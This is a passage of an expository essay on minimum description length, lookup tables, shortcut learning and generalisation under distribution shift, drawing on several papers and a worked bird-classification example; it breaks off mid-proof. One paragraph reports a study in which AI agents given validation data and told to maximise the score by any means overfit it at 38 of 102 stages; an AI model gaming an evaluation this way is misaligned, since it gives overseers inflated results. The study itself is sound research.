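# Description length, lookup tables and generalisation failure under distribution shift

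## Description length, lookup tables and distribution shift

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the explanation of data that minimises the total number of bits needed to state the explanation and to write down the data using it. In machine learning, this bears on the practical question of why two models can score alike on their training data and on fresh data of the same kind, yet only one of them fails when conditions change.

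Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, ran an experiment of this form. They trained two small language models with the same architecture to work out nested arithmetic expressions, such as the square of a doubled number plus one, with answers modulo 10. Before producing each symbol, one model read the whole written record of the calculation, while the other read only the current subproblem. On calculations in the longer half of the training range, both gave the right final answer 99.6% of the time. On calculations a quarter to a half longer than the training limit, the model that read only the current subproblem was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the model that read the whole record.

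*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper reports such procedures in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records. In some cases, predictors that behaved differently in use had been trained identically except for the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training. These predictors compute different rules, but their scores on familiar data don't show which rule each one computes. Another way to compare the rules is by description length, which is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the bits needed to encode whatever it leaves unexplained.

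Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978, influenced partly by Andrei Kolmogorov's work on the complexity of strings (*Minimum Description Length Revisited*, 2019). Peter Grünwald later explained it at length in a tutorial and a book.

### From probabilities to bits

A code assigns a string of 0s and 1s, called a codeword, to every possible outcome. MDL uses prefix codes, in which no codeword begins another, so a reader can tell where each one ends. Short codewords are scarce, since there are only two strings of one bit and four of two bits. The Kraft inequality quantifies this scarcity. A prefix code with codeword lengths L(z) exists exactly when the sum of 2^(−L(z)) over all outcomes z is at most 1.

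One can read that sum as a sum of probabilities. Every code then corresponds to a probability distribution, and vice versa, with an outcome of probability p taking −log₂ p bits to encode. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls this correspondence the most important observation of the tutorial. A fair coin toss takes 1 bit. An outcome with probability 0.95 takes 0.07 bits, and the alternative, with probability 0.05, takes 4.3. Fractions of a bit make sense because one encodes a long sequence as a whole and rounds up only once.

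Grünwald's illustration uses three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program prints it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and with overwhelming probability no program much shorter than the sequence itself will print it. In the third, about a fifth of the digits are 1s, in no discernible order, and a code designed for a coin with that bias compresses it to roughly 7,200 bits. An unbalanced sequence therefore takes fewer bits to encode than a balanced one of the same length, even when nobody can predict where the rarer digit will fall. This fact is used later to calculate the description length of a list of exceptions.

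Choosing between models by description length also requires counting the bits needed to describe the model. The earliest method is the two-part code, which encodes a hypothesis H and then the data D with the help of H. The MDL choice is the H that minimises the total length, L(H) + L(D|H). Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to encode. A polynomial of degree n − 1 passes through all n points and leaves no errors, but it has as many coefficients as there are points. The total is usually smallest for a polynomial of intermediate degree.

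If a description can be any computer program that outputs the data, the length of the shortest one is the data's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant. No program can find the shortest program for every data set, so practical work uses narrower codes with computable lengths.

The two-part code is awkward for neural networks. A network with a million parameters, at 32 bits each, takes 32 million bits to state, but the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, take only 166,000 bits without a model. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) used the prequential code to show that this comparison is misleading. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces the principle behind the prequential code to the statistician Philip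 Dawid in 1984.

The code can be explained as a message from Alice, who has the photographs and their labels, to Bob, who has only the photographs. They first agree on a network design, a training procedure and a random seed, so that the same data will give them exactly the same network. Alice sends the first few labels using log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. Both train on those labels and get the same rough network. Alice then encodes the next batch with that network's probabilities, using −log₂ p bits for a label to which the network gave probability p. Bob can decode the batch because he has the same probabilities. They both retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has every label. He can then train the final network himself, so Alice doesn't need to send its weights.

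Blier and Ollivier applied this to MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. Encoding the labels took 199,000 bits at the plain rate and 4,100 bits with the prequential code, using a network that reached 99.5% accuracy on test images. On CIFAR-10, the prequential code reduced the total from 166,000 bits to 45,300.

The total code length still includes the model's description length, because the early batches were encoded when the network predicted badly and each label took many bits. If Bob had started with the finished network, those labels would have taken fewer bits, and the difference is an estimate of the network's own description length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) measures model length this way. By this measure, a simple model is one that the training procedure learns from few examples, so simplicity depends partly on the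 learner.

### Why a lookup table saves nothing

A lookup table stores the answer for each training case and contains no rule. Suppose there are N cases and two equally common labels. Alice can send the labels plainly for N bits. Alternatively she can send a lookup table first and then the labels given the table. The second part is now free, because the table settles every label. But the table is a list of N labels, so the first part costs N bits. Whatever she saves on the labels she spends on the table. (This even flatters the table, since it assumes that Bob has the cases in the same order. A table that had to recognise each case from its features would cost more.)

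The prequential code gives the same total. A learner that only stores answers has nothing stored for the next case, so it can do no better than give each label probability one half, and every label takes 1 bit to encode.

A cleverer encoding can shorten the table only if the labels contain a pattern, and then the saving comes from the pattern. Blier and Ollivier state this formally for n labels drawn at random from K classes. With probability at least 1 − 2^(−δ), no code can describe them in fewer than n log₂ K − δ − 1 bits. The proof is by counting, since there are K^n possible label sequences and far too few short programs to give each sequence its own. For coin tosses, Grünwald puts the chance of saving more than 20 bits at less than one in a million.

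Training accuracy cannot reveal a lookup table, because image networks can reach 100% training accuracy even on random labels. Blier and Ollivier gave a network MNIST images with random labels and trained it by a method that counts the information in the weights as part of the description length. The description length settled at that of the uncompressed labels, and the weights ended up holding no information about the labels. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) uses description length in a philosophical criterion, under which a pattern in data is real only if some description of it is shorter than enumeration and also predicts better than chance, and a system that only memorises meets neither condition.

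A table also grows with the data, while a rule stays the same length. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) offers this difference as a speculative explanation of grokking, in which some networks switch late and rather suddenly from memorising to generalising. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) reports evidence consistent with this explanation. In networks learning modular multiplication, the network's estimated complexity rose as it memorised and fell as it came to generalise.

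This argument depends partly on the labels being equally frequent. Yang and colleagues give a case where a short list has a shorter description than the general rule. The task is to accept strings made of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s, and the training set is every string of up to four symbols. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. Specifying those two among roughly thirty strings takes about 9 bits, whereas a balanced set of thirty labels would take 30. The 9 bits encode the rule "always reject" with two exceptions, rather than a plain lookup table, so the result rejects every longer string that it should accept.

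### Shortcuts, environments and shifts

Most rules that fail in practice generalise better than a lookup table but less well than their test results suggest. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. Some rules fit the training data but fail on new cases from the same source; a lookup table is the extreme example. Other rules, called shortcuts, pass that test too but fail when the source changes. For example, a classifier that has learned to detect grass instead of cows does well on ordinary photographs but fails when the cow is on a beach.

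Shortcuts pass tests in which the training and test cases are independent draws from one distribution, meaning that every case comes from the same source with the same probabilities and no case influences another. Shuffling a data set and holding part of it back creates such a test. A correlation in the training part will also be present in the held-out part, so the test cannot expose a rule that relies on it.

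Yang and colleagues define a shortcut more narrowly, as a predictor that agrees with the intended rule on every training input and has a shorter description. That suits a theorem, but it assumes that the rules that fail under new conditions are the short ones, which we would like to test. It is safer to define a shortcut as any rule, of any length, that predicts well on the training distribution through a correlation that can break elsewhere. Under this wider definition, a shortcut may also get some training cases wrong. To fit the training data perfectly, a learner must then add an exception list that stores corrections for those cases.

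A causal rule, by contrast, follows the mechanism that produces the answer. A bird counts as a waterbird because of its species, which shows in its bill, feet and feathers, and not because of the pond behind it.

An environment is one set of conditions under which data arise, such as one hospital or one camera. Marty and colleagues write the whole distribution as a mixture of environments, where each environment e occurs with probability p(e) and has its own relation between inputs x and labels y. They define a distribution shift as a change in p(e) between training and use. In ordinary usage, the term covers any difference between training and use, including an environment absent from training. For example, a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from several hospitals and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. Geirhos and colleagues explain that the network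 had learned to recognise the hospital system, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) lists the same case alongside COVID-19 detectors that relied on shortcuts and tissue-slide classifiers whose measured accuracy was inflated because training and test slides came from the same sites.

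The causal rule may not be the most accurate one on the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect a doctor's judgement that cannot be recovered from the rest of the image, so the most accurate predictor on such data would use it, even though the ink will be missing when the classifier is used before a doctor has examined the patient.

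### Birds on water and on land

A running example will illustrate the description length of each of these. The task is to label birds "water" or "land" from photographs, and the two labels are equally common. Alice and Bob both have the photographs, so only the labels need coding. The description lengths below are invented for illustration, and a different description language would change them.

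A lookup table takes 1 bit per label. The rule "go by the background" takes 20 bits to state and is right on 95% of the training cases. The rule "go by the bird's shape" takes 300 bits and is always right.

The background rule needs an exception list, whose length can be calculated from the lopsided sequence above. The list has a 0 for each bird the rule gets right and a 1 for each it gets wrong. Because there are only two labels, Bob can recover every correct label from the rule and this list. Each 0 takes 0.074 bits and each 1 takes 4.32, so with 95% 0s and 5% 1s the average is 0.286 bits per bird. In general, an exception list takes about N × H(error rate) bits, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q) is the entropy of a coin with bias q, and H(0.05) = 0.286.

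| Description | Stated once | For each bird | Total for N birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | nothing | 1 bit | N |
| Background rule with exception list | 20 bits | 0.286 bits | 20 + 0.286N |
| Shape rule | 300 bits | nothing | 300 |

All three descriptions reproduce the training labels without error. For 500 birds they are 500, 163 and 300 bits long, though their order by length changes with the number of birds.

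The example is modelled on a real data set, Waterbirds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes how it was made by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto landscapes from another. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. In the test images, each kind is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so the background rule's accuracy drops from 95% to 50%. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) gives the training counts: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The exceptions are therefore 240 of 4,795 images, almost exactly 5%. Listing them would take about 1,370 bits, or 5.7 bits per exception, mostly to record where the exceptions are. Waterbirds has more than three landbirds for every waterbird, so encoding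 each label without a rule would take only about 0.78 bits. The example uses equal numbers of each so that the lookup table takes 1 bit per label.

Trained models can also learn a shortcut with an exception list. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of increasing size on Waterbirds and on a set of celebrity portraits. They concluded that models large enough to fit every training image tend to use the misleading feature and memorise the minority of images that contradict it. They proposed that, among the solutions that fit every image, such models favour the one that requires memorising fewer examples, which is close to a description-length argument.

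The literature contains three views of how description length affects generalisation. The first is that shorter descriptions generalise, because there are few short rules and a wrong one is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. The second is that the shortest description is often a shortcut, so a learner that compresses well will choose a rule that fails when conditions change. The third is that causal models become the shortest descriptions once the data come from varied conditions, because a shortcut then needs new corrections wherever its correlation fails.

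## The view that shorter descriptions generalise better

The view that shorter descriptions generalise better is based on a counting argument. A prefix code can encode at most 2^k predictors in k bits or fewer, whereas there are so many long predictors that some bad ones will fit almost any training set.

Yang and colleagues, in their paper on recursive language models, use a standard theorem that turns this into a guarantee. Fix a code for predictors before seeing any data, and let |f| be the length of predictor f in bits. Draw n training examples independently from one distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor f that fits all n examples has an error rate of at most

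(|f| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

on new examples from the same distribution. Here δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky training set, and lowering it loosens the bound only slightly. The code has to come first because anyone who chose it after seeing the data could give a favourite predictor a one-bit name.

### Why the bound holds

A single predictor with true error rate p gets all n examples right with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np). A predictor that is wrong 5% of the time has a 0.6% chance of fitting 100 examples, and about 5 chances in 10^23 of fitting 1,000.

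But there may be infinitely many predictors, and a small chance of failure for each could add up to a large one. We can prevent this by giving each predictor h its own threshold, (|h| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, which is higher for longer predictors. If the true error rate of h is above this threshold, then h fits all the examples with probability at most δ × 2^(−|h|). This bound comes from substituting the threshold for p in e^(−np).

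The chance that at least one such bad predictor fits is at most the sum of δ × 2^(−|h|) over all predictors. By the Kraft inequality, the sum of 2^(−|h|) is at most 1, so that chance is at most δ.

This argument doesn't require the world to be simple. If no short rule fits the data, the bound is weak but still holds. If the true rule has a short description, the learner doesn't need to be given that rule. The MDL learner in this theorem picks the shortest predictor that fits, and the true rule is one of the candidates, so the predictor it picks is never longer than the true rule.

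In the bird example, suppose there are 10,000 training photographs and δ = 0.05. The shape rule takes 300 bits, so its error rate is at most (300 × 0.693 + 3.0)/10,000, or 2.1%. A lookup table takes at least 10,000 bits, which gives a bound of at least 69%. This bound is useless, because tossing a coin would give an error rate of about 50%. More photographs wouldn't help, because the table grows by at least one bit per photograph, which keeps the bound at 69% or higher.

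Searching a much larger class of predictors also raises the bound only slightly. Replacing a hand-built class with one a million times larger adds about 20 bits, since log₂ of a million is about 20. With 10,000 examples, that raises the bound by 0.14 percentage points. Yang and colleagues found something similar in their arithmetic experiment. On new expressions of the same kind as the training set, the model that read the whole record needed more training examples than the model that read only the current subproblem, but it caught up once it had enough.

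### What this implies for neural networks

Networks often get some training cases wrong, and nobody hands over a 300-bit description of them. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a version of the bound that copes with both difficulties. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error rate is at most the training error plus

√((|f| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

|f| can be the size of the trained network's compressed file plus a small logarithmic term. The square root makes this version weaker for a rule with no training errors, and the shape rule's error bound rises from 2.1% to 10.3%. But this version also gives a guarantee for the background rule without its exception list. The table uses whichever version applies, again with 10,000 birds and δ = 0.05.

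| Predictor | Length in bits | Training error | Guaranteed error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape rule | 300 | 0% | 2.1% |
| Background rule alone | 20 | 5% | 7.9% |
| Background rule with exception list | at least 2,884 | 0% | 20% |
| Lookup table | at least 10,000 | 0% | 69% |

Wilson argues against the widespread position, put forward by Zhang and colleagues in 2016 and again in 2021, that deep learning requires a rethinking of generalisation. Their evidence was that large image networks can fit random labels yet still predict well when trained on real ones. Older theory does not easily explain this, because measures such as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension rate a whole class of predictors by its capacity to fit arbitrary labels, and they give no useful guarantee for a class that can fit anything. Wilson replies that description length rates only the predictor that training returns.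 A network may compress well after fitting real labels, but it cannot after fitting random ones.

Wilson calls the general recipe a soft inductive bias, which favours simple functions without ruling any out. One example is a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty that rises with the power of each term. If the points lie on a line, the fitted curve is a line, and higher powers are used only when they are needed to fit the data. On three regression problems of differing complexity, this polynomial did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial at every training set size. Wilson adds that larger networks often compress to smaller files after training than smaller networks do, though why this happens is still an open question.

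For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the formula's second term stays below ten percentage points only if the network's description is shorter than about 1,400 bits. Storing a network in the ordinary way takes millions of bits. Researchers have still obtained useful guarantees by using a special compression scheme and tighter, related bounds. Wilson cites a result by Lotfi and colleagues, who showed that a network with millions of parameters has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with probability at least 95%. Random guessing among the ten classes would be wrong 90% of the time.

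A guarantee for short rules is of little use if real problems have no short rules. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem seems to strengthen this worry. It states that every learner is right on exactly half of the cases it hasn't seen, averaged over all possible ways of labelling the cases with two labels. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, answer that almost all possible labellings are incompressible, but real ones can be compressed. They used trained networks to compress the labels of real data sets, counting the network and the decoding software in the compressed length. On most of the data sets they tried, the result was far shorter than the plain list of labels.

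They then tested networks on data the networks weren't designed for. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained a network built for photographs on these images. It predicted well, and a bound on its error based on its compressed size came close to its actual test error. They also measured the probabilities that GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, assigned to number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas. The probability fell exponentially as the formula grew longer. GPT-2, an earlier model, produced simple repeating sequences unusually often even with random weights, before it had been trained on any text.

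The same paper applies the bound to the choice between models. Someone who picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 validation examples should, the authors calculate, find a gap of less than 3.4 percentage points between validation and test error, with probability above 99%. (Their formula in fact gives 2.4.)

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 possible combinations of seven binary inputs. There are 2^128 such functions. The researchers drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times, recorded which function each draw produced, and estimated each function's complexity K with a standard compression method. The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−K), while the number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K. The two effects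 cancel, so a random draw is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity. The proof above uses essentially the same 2^(−K) weighting for predictors.

Mingard and colleagues weakened this simplicity bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked among them at random did no better than chance. The network with the strong bias predicted simple target functions well, while the one with the weak bias did much worse. Both did badly on very complex targets. Even under the weak bias, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times likelier than the average one, but this was not enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. In larger networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a weaker bias also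 went with more test errors.

This is good evidence that simplicity matters, because the researchers changed the bias and held the task fixed. However, it concerns which functions are likely before training, so it doesn't show whether training then settles on the shortest description that fits.

### Do shorter descriptions predict better test results?

A more direct test is to train many networks on one task and see whether those with shorter descriptions generalise better. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained 540 image networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They varied the depth, the random seed and several training settings. For each network they calculated the prequential regret, the number of extra bits the prequential code takes because Bob doesn't start with the finished network. They made precise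 the idea that these bits describe the network by proving that the regret is, on average, at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, provided the network fits its training data closely without memorising it too strongly.

They sent the labels in 40 batches of increasing size and compared the regret with the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on training and test data. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.92, whether they measured the gap in errors or in loss (the average penalty for putting too little probability on the right label). An earlier measure, which estimates how much information the weights hold about the training set, had a correlation of only 0.08 with the gap in errors and 0.25 with the gap in loss. On CIFAR-100, the regret again correlated with the gap, except for three networks that had hardly learned the task and did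 not meet the theorem's conditions.

The prequential code scores each batch before the network has trained on it, so its length is a running total of errors on unseen data. Subtracting the finished network's training loss gives something close to a generalisation gap by construction, which makes the correlation less surprising. The result is useful because it shows that one can estimate the gap without a test set, but it is weaker evidence that short descriptions cause good generalisation.

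The theorem's guarantee is also very loose. At 95% confidence, it multiplies the expected regret by 40. A regret of 20,000 bits, which is less than half the length of Blier and Ollivier's whole code for CIFAR-10, would become 800,000 bits in the bound, for 50,000 labels.

Researchers reuse the same validation data for years, trying one model after another and keeping whichever scores best. In theory they should overfit those data, but they mostly haven't. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether this is because successful research strategies have short descriptions. They used AI agents because, unlike a human researcher, an agent can start again with no memory of earlier work.

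One agent, the explorer, improved a model over up to several hundred attempts, seeing its validation score each time. A second agent condensed the winning strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A third agent, the reproducer, received the prompt and the training data but neither the explorer's code nor the validation data. Across eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 stages. An agent given an empty prompt only matched the explorer's first attempt.

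In one case the explorer had made about 30 unusual choices in designing a small language model. A 16-token prompt was enough to reproduce the model's performance. An eight-token prompt left out the batch size and two other settings, and performance dropped sharply.

The researchers also restricted the explorer's feedback to one bit per attempt, which showed only whether the attempt beat the best score so far. The explorer did as well as or slightly better than before on all eight tasks. Few sequences of such answers are possible, so the counting argument applies to the explorer's own models. On the five classification tasks, the argument gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, for the gap between validation and held-out accuracy. The actual gaps were no more than 1.9 points.

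Bertran and colleagues tested the explanation by trying to provoke a case where short prompts would not work. They gave explorers direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 stages, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the score at all 38 of these stages, and at 6 of the other 64. An advantage that depends on particular validation examples evidently doesn't fit into a short prompt, or doesn't help an agent without those examples.

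This experiment is the more persuasive of the two because it includes a case where the description should be long, and the prediction is correct. But the prompt describes a training strategy, not the resulting network, whose weights can depend on the training data in any way. The prompts are also short only for a reader that already knows a lot about machine learning. The formal guarantee for the reproducer is loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, a 32-token prompt gives a margin of about 20 percentage points.

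### Where the guarantee stops

All these guarantees apply only to error on the distribution that supplied the training examples. In the table, the background rule's error rate is guaranteed to be at most 7.9%, and its actual rate on that distribution is 5%. When half the birds appear on the other background, the distribution has changed, so the theorem no longer applies, and the rule is wrong half the time.

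Two rules can both have excellent guarantees on the training distribution and disagree completely outside it. Had every training bird appeared on its usual background, the background rule would have made no training errors, and its bound would be 0.17%, about a twelfth of the shape rule's. Yang and colleagues note that the theorem compares rules on the training distribution and so cannot distinguish between two that differ only outside it. The most troubling case is a shortcut with a shorter description than the intended rule. Goldblum and colleagues likewise separate their claim from a model's failure on inputs from a different distribution. The experiments above have the same limit, since their test data come from the same source as their training data.

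A guarantee on the error rate still holds, in weaker form, when the new conditions contain only familiar cases in new proportions. If no kind of case becomes more than c times as common, the error rate can grow by a factor of at most c. In the bird example, birds on the unusual background go from 5% of cases to 50%, so c is 10. The upper limit on the shape rule's error rate therefore rises from 2.1% to 21%, and the background rule's rises from 7.9% to 79%, which is too high to be useful. There is no guarantee for cases that never occurred in training, because no such factor exists for them.

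### Predicting a source that changes

An older result does not assume a fixed distribution. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence by averaging the predictions of all programs that might be generating it, with less weight on longer programs. Marcus Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives the general error bounds. His *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (2006) explicitly presents the theory as covering sequences whose items need not be independent draws from one distribution.

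In this theory, a source is anything that assigns a probability to the next symbol given all the earlier ones. K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes source ν. The universal predictor ξ is a mixture in which each computable source ν starts with weight 2^(−K(ν)). After each symbol, sources that gave that symbol a high probability gain weight and the others lose weight.

The central bound is that the universal predictor ξ needs at most K(μ) more bits to encode a sequence than someone who knew the true source μ from the start, however long the sequence is. The mixture ξ includes μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)), so ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x) for every sequence x. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the bound.

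This limits how many errors the universal predictor can make. Suppose the source is deterministic, with two possible symbols. Whenever the predictor guesses wrong, it gave the right symbol a probability of at most one half, so that symbol took at least 1 bit to encode. The total is at most K(μ) bits, so the predictor can make at most K(μ) wrong guesses. For a random source, where even the best predictor makes E errors, the universal predictor makes at most 2S + 2√(ES) more, where S is at most K(μ) ln 2. If K(μ) is 300 bits and E is 10,000, the bound is about 3,300 extra errors. The excess grows more slowly than E, so it matters less as the sequence goes on.

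Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, stress how little this assumes, since the source can be any computable one, including one that changes over time. Suppose labels follow one 300-bit rule for the first 10,000 cases and an unrelated 300-bit rule from then on. A program for the whole sequence has to contain both rules, the time of the switch, which takes about 14 bits, and a little code to join them. Its length is therefore a little over 600 bits. That is also the limit on the number of wrong guesses over an unlimited future, so the shift raises the limit by no more than the number of bits needed to describe it.

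The universal predictor is not computable, so practical systems can only approximate it. The bound limits the total number of errors but not when they occur. In the example, the first 10,000 labels contain no information about the second rule, so about 300 errors could come right after the switch, when a user is relying on the predictor's long record of success.

The learner must also keep seeing outcomes, because each prediction in the theorem uses every earlier symbol, including those after the change. In classification, Hutter's framework likewise has the learner guess the label of each case and then receive the correct one. A learner that receives each bird's true label can therefore recover when the backgrounds change. A classifier that relies on the background and gets no labels after training will keep misclassifying about half the birds.

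## The view that the shortest description is often a shortcut

The guarantee for short predictors relies on an MDL learner never picking a rule longer than the true one. But the learner may pick a shorter one, and Yang and colleagues base the opposing view on this possibility. They define a shortcut narrowly, as a rule that is shorter than the intended one and fits all the training data. If even one shortcut exists, an MDL learner cannot return the intended rule. More data of the same kind won't help as long as the shortcut keeps getting every case right.

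### Two examples

The first example is the task of accepting a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. Listing the two accepted training strings takes about 9 bits. Describing the intended rule, which has to compare the lengths of the two blocks, can easily take more, in which case an MDL learner would choose the list.

The list gets longer as the training strings do. When the training set contains every string of up to ten symbols, the list has five entries out of 2,047 strings and takes 48 bits. It takes 188 bits when the set contains every string of up to twenty symbols. The general rule stays the same length, so it eventually becomes shorter than the list.

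Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, worked out how long the training strings must be before the simplest rule that fits them is certain to be the true one. For a finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and remembers only which of c states it is in, all strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough. For five states, that means strings of up to eight symbols. The equal-blocks rule needs a more powerful description, a context-free grammar. Some finite length is enough for each grammar, but no computable formula gives a sufficient length from the grammar's size. With such a formula, a program could compare any two grammars on strings up to that length and so decide whether they generate the same strings, which no program can do for every pair.

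Chen and colleagues also proved that no other learner can guarantee success with shorter training strings than the learner that picks the simplest fitting rule needs. Below that length, two rules of the permitted complexity agree on every training string, so a learner that chooses correctly when one is true will be wrong when the other is. The training strings are therefore a problem as well as the preference for short rules, because they don't determine the answer and a learner needs other information to get it right.

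Yang and colleagues' second example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Each graph has two marked points. In training, the positive cases are single rings with the marked points exactly opposite each other, and the negative cases are pairs of separate rings with one marked point on each. The intended rule has to measure the distance between the marked points and compare it with half the ring's length. A rule that only checks whether a path joins the two points also gets every training case right, but it wrongly gives a positive answer for a ring of six points where the marked points are neighbours.

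Unlike the list of strings, the path rule works on new graphs of the same kind as the training graphs, however large they are, so a held-out test set of such graphs would not reveal that the rule is a shortcut.

These examples concern an ideal learner that always finds the shortest rule. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained actual networks on a related task, where the intended rule was to find whether a path exists. The networks were transformers, the kind behind most language models, and had two layers. They got nearly every graph completely right when tested on new random graphs of the kind used in training, but almost none right when the graphs were made of two separate chains of ten points.

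Ye and colleagues attribute this to a rule that counts the lines at each point and predicts a path between any two points that both have many. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can follow paths of up to 3^L steps, or nine steps for two layers, which is enough for the chains. But many of the training graphs had longer paths, and these pushed training towards the counting rule. When the researchers removed those graphs, both simplified and standard transformers learned the path-finding algorithm. This is clear evidence that trained networks learn shortcuts, but description length may not be the reason. The network could not compute the right rule for the graphs with longer paths, so counting lines was useful regardless of which rule was shorter.

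### Earlier work on shortcuts and simplicity

The idea that networks learn an easy rule instead of the intended one is older than this argument about description length. Geirhos and colleagues illustrated it with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing when position no longer indicated the shape, because it had learned where the shapes were. Counting white pixels would also have fitted the training pictures, because the moons were smaller.

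Geirhos and colleagues argue that how easy a rule is to learn depends on the network's architecture, the training data, the loss function and the training method. For example, a convolutional network could not have used the position shortcut, because it processes every part of an image in the same way. They did not measure ease of learning in bits. They compare shortcut learning to an experiment in which rats seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint.

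In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by counting the straight pieces needed in a boundary between two classes. In one set of experiments, each data point was a list of 50 numbers, any one of which was enough to determine the label. A single threshold on the first number separated the classes. For each of the other numbers, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds.

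The trained networks used only the first number. Scrambling all the others did not affect performance, whereas scrambling the first reduced it to chance. This remained true with 249 banded numbers and one simple one. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images made by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph, with 0 always above a car and 1 always above a truck. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy by using only the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% when trained on the photographs alone.

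They then made the simple number less reliable, so that it predicted the right label only 95% of the time, while the banded numbers still predicted it perfectly. The networks still relied on the simple number and got about 5% of test cases wrong. They got at least 98% of the training cases right, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions. Without the simple number, networks of the same sizes learned the banded ones perfectly from the same amount of data. This bias is stronger than description length alone predicts, because a learner that compresses would have to encode every exception and would switch to the banded numbers once there were enough exceptions. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs removed the bias.

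Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such work uses partly artificial data because "feature" has no general definition. They rigorously define simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer. Applying the results to ordinary data also requires assuming that misleading features are simple, which Shah and colleagues only hypothesise.

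A shortcut does not always have the shortest description. Marty and colleagues built a digit task in which each image had a watermark from a set of patterns specific to its environment. Using the watermarks meant memorising many arbitrary patterns, so this shortcut could take longer to describe than the digit's shape. In that case, a preference for short descriptions protects against the shortcut, at least until there is enough data to justify the longer description.

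### Why a shorter rule depends on irrelevant context

Yang and colleagues also proved a theorem about how shortcuts fail. It applies when part of each input determines the right answer and the rest is irrelevant. In the bird example, the relevant part is the bird, which can be isolated by cutting it out and placing it on a blank background. The proof uses the fact that repeating this step on the cut-out changes nothing.

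Suppose that every training bird is on its usual background and that the shortest rule for labelling the cut-outs correctly takes 300 bits. The background rule sees whole photographs and gets all the training labels right with 20 bits. The theorem implies that the background rule must change its answer for at least one training bird when only the surroundings change. The proof is by contradiction:

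1. Assume that the 20-bit rule always gives the same answer for the same bird, whatever surrounds it.
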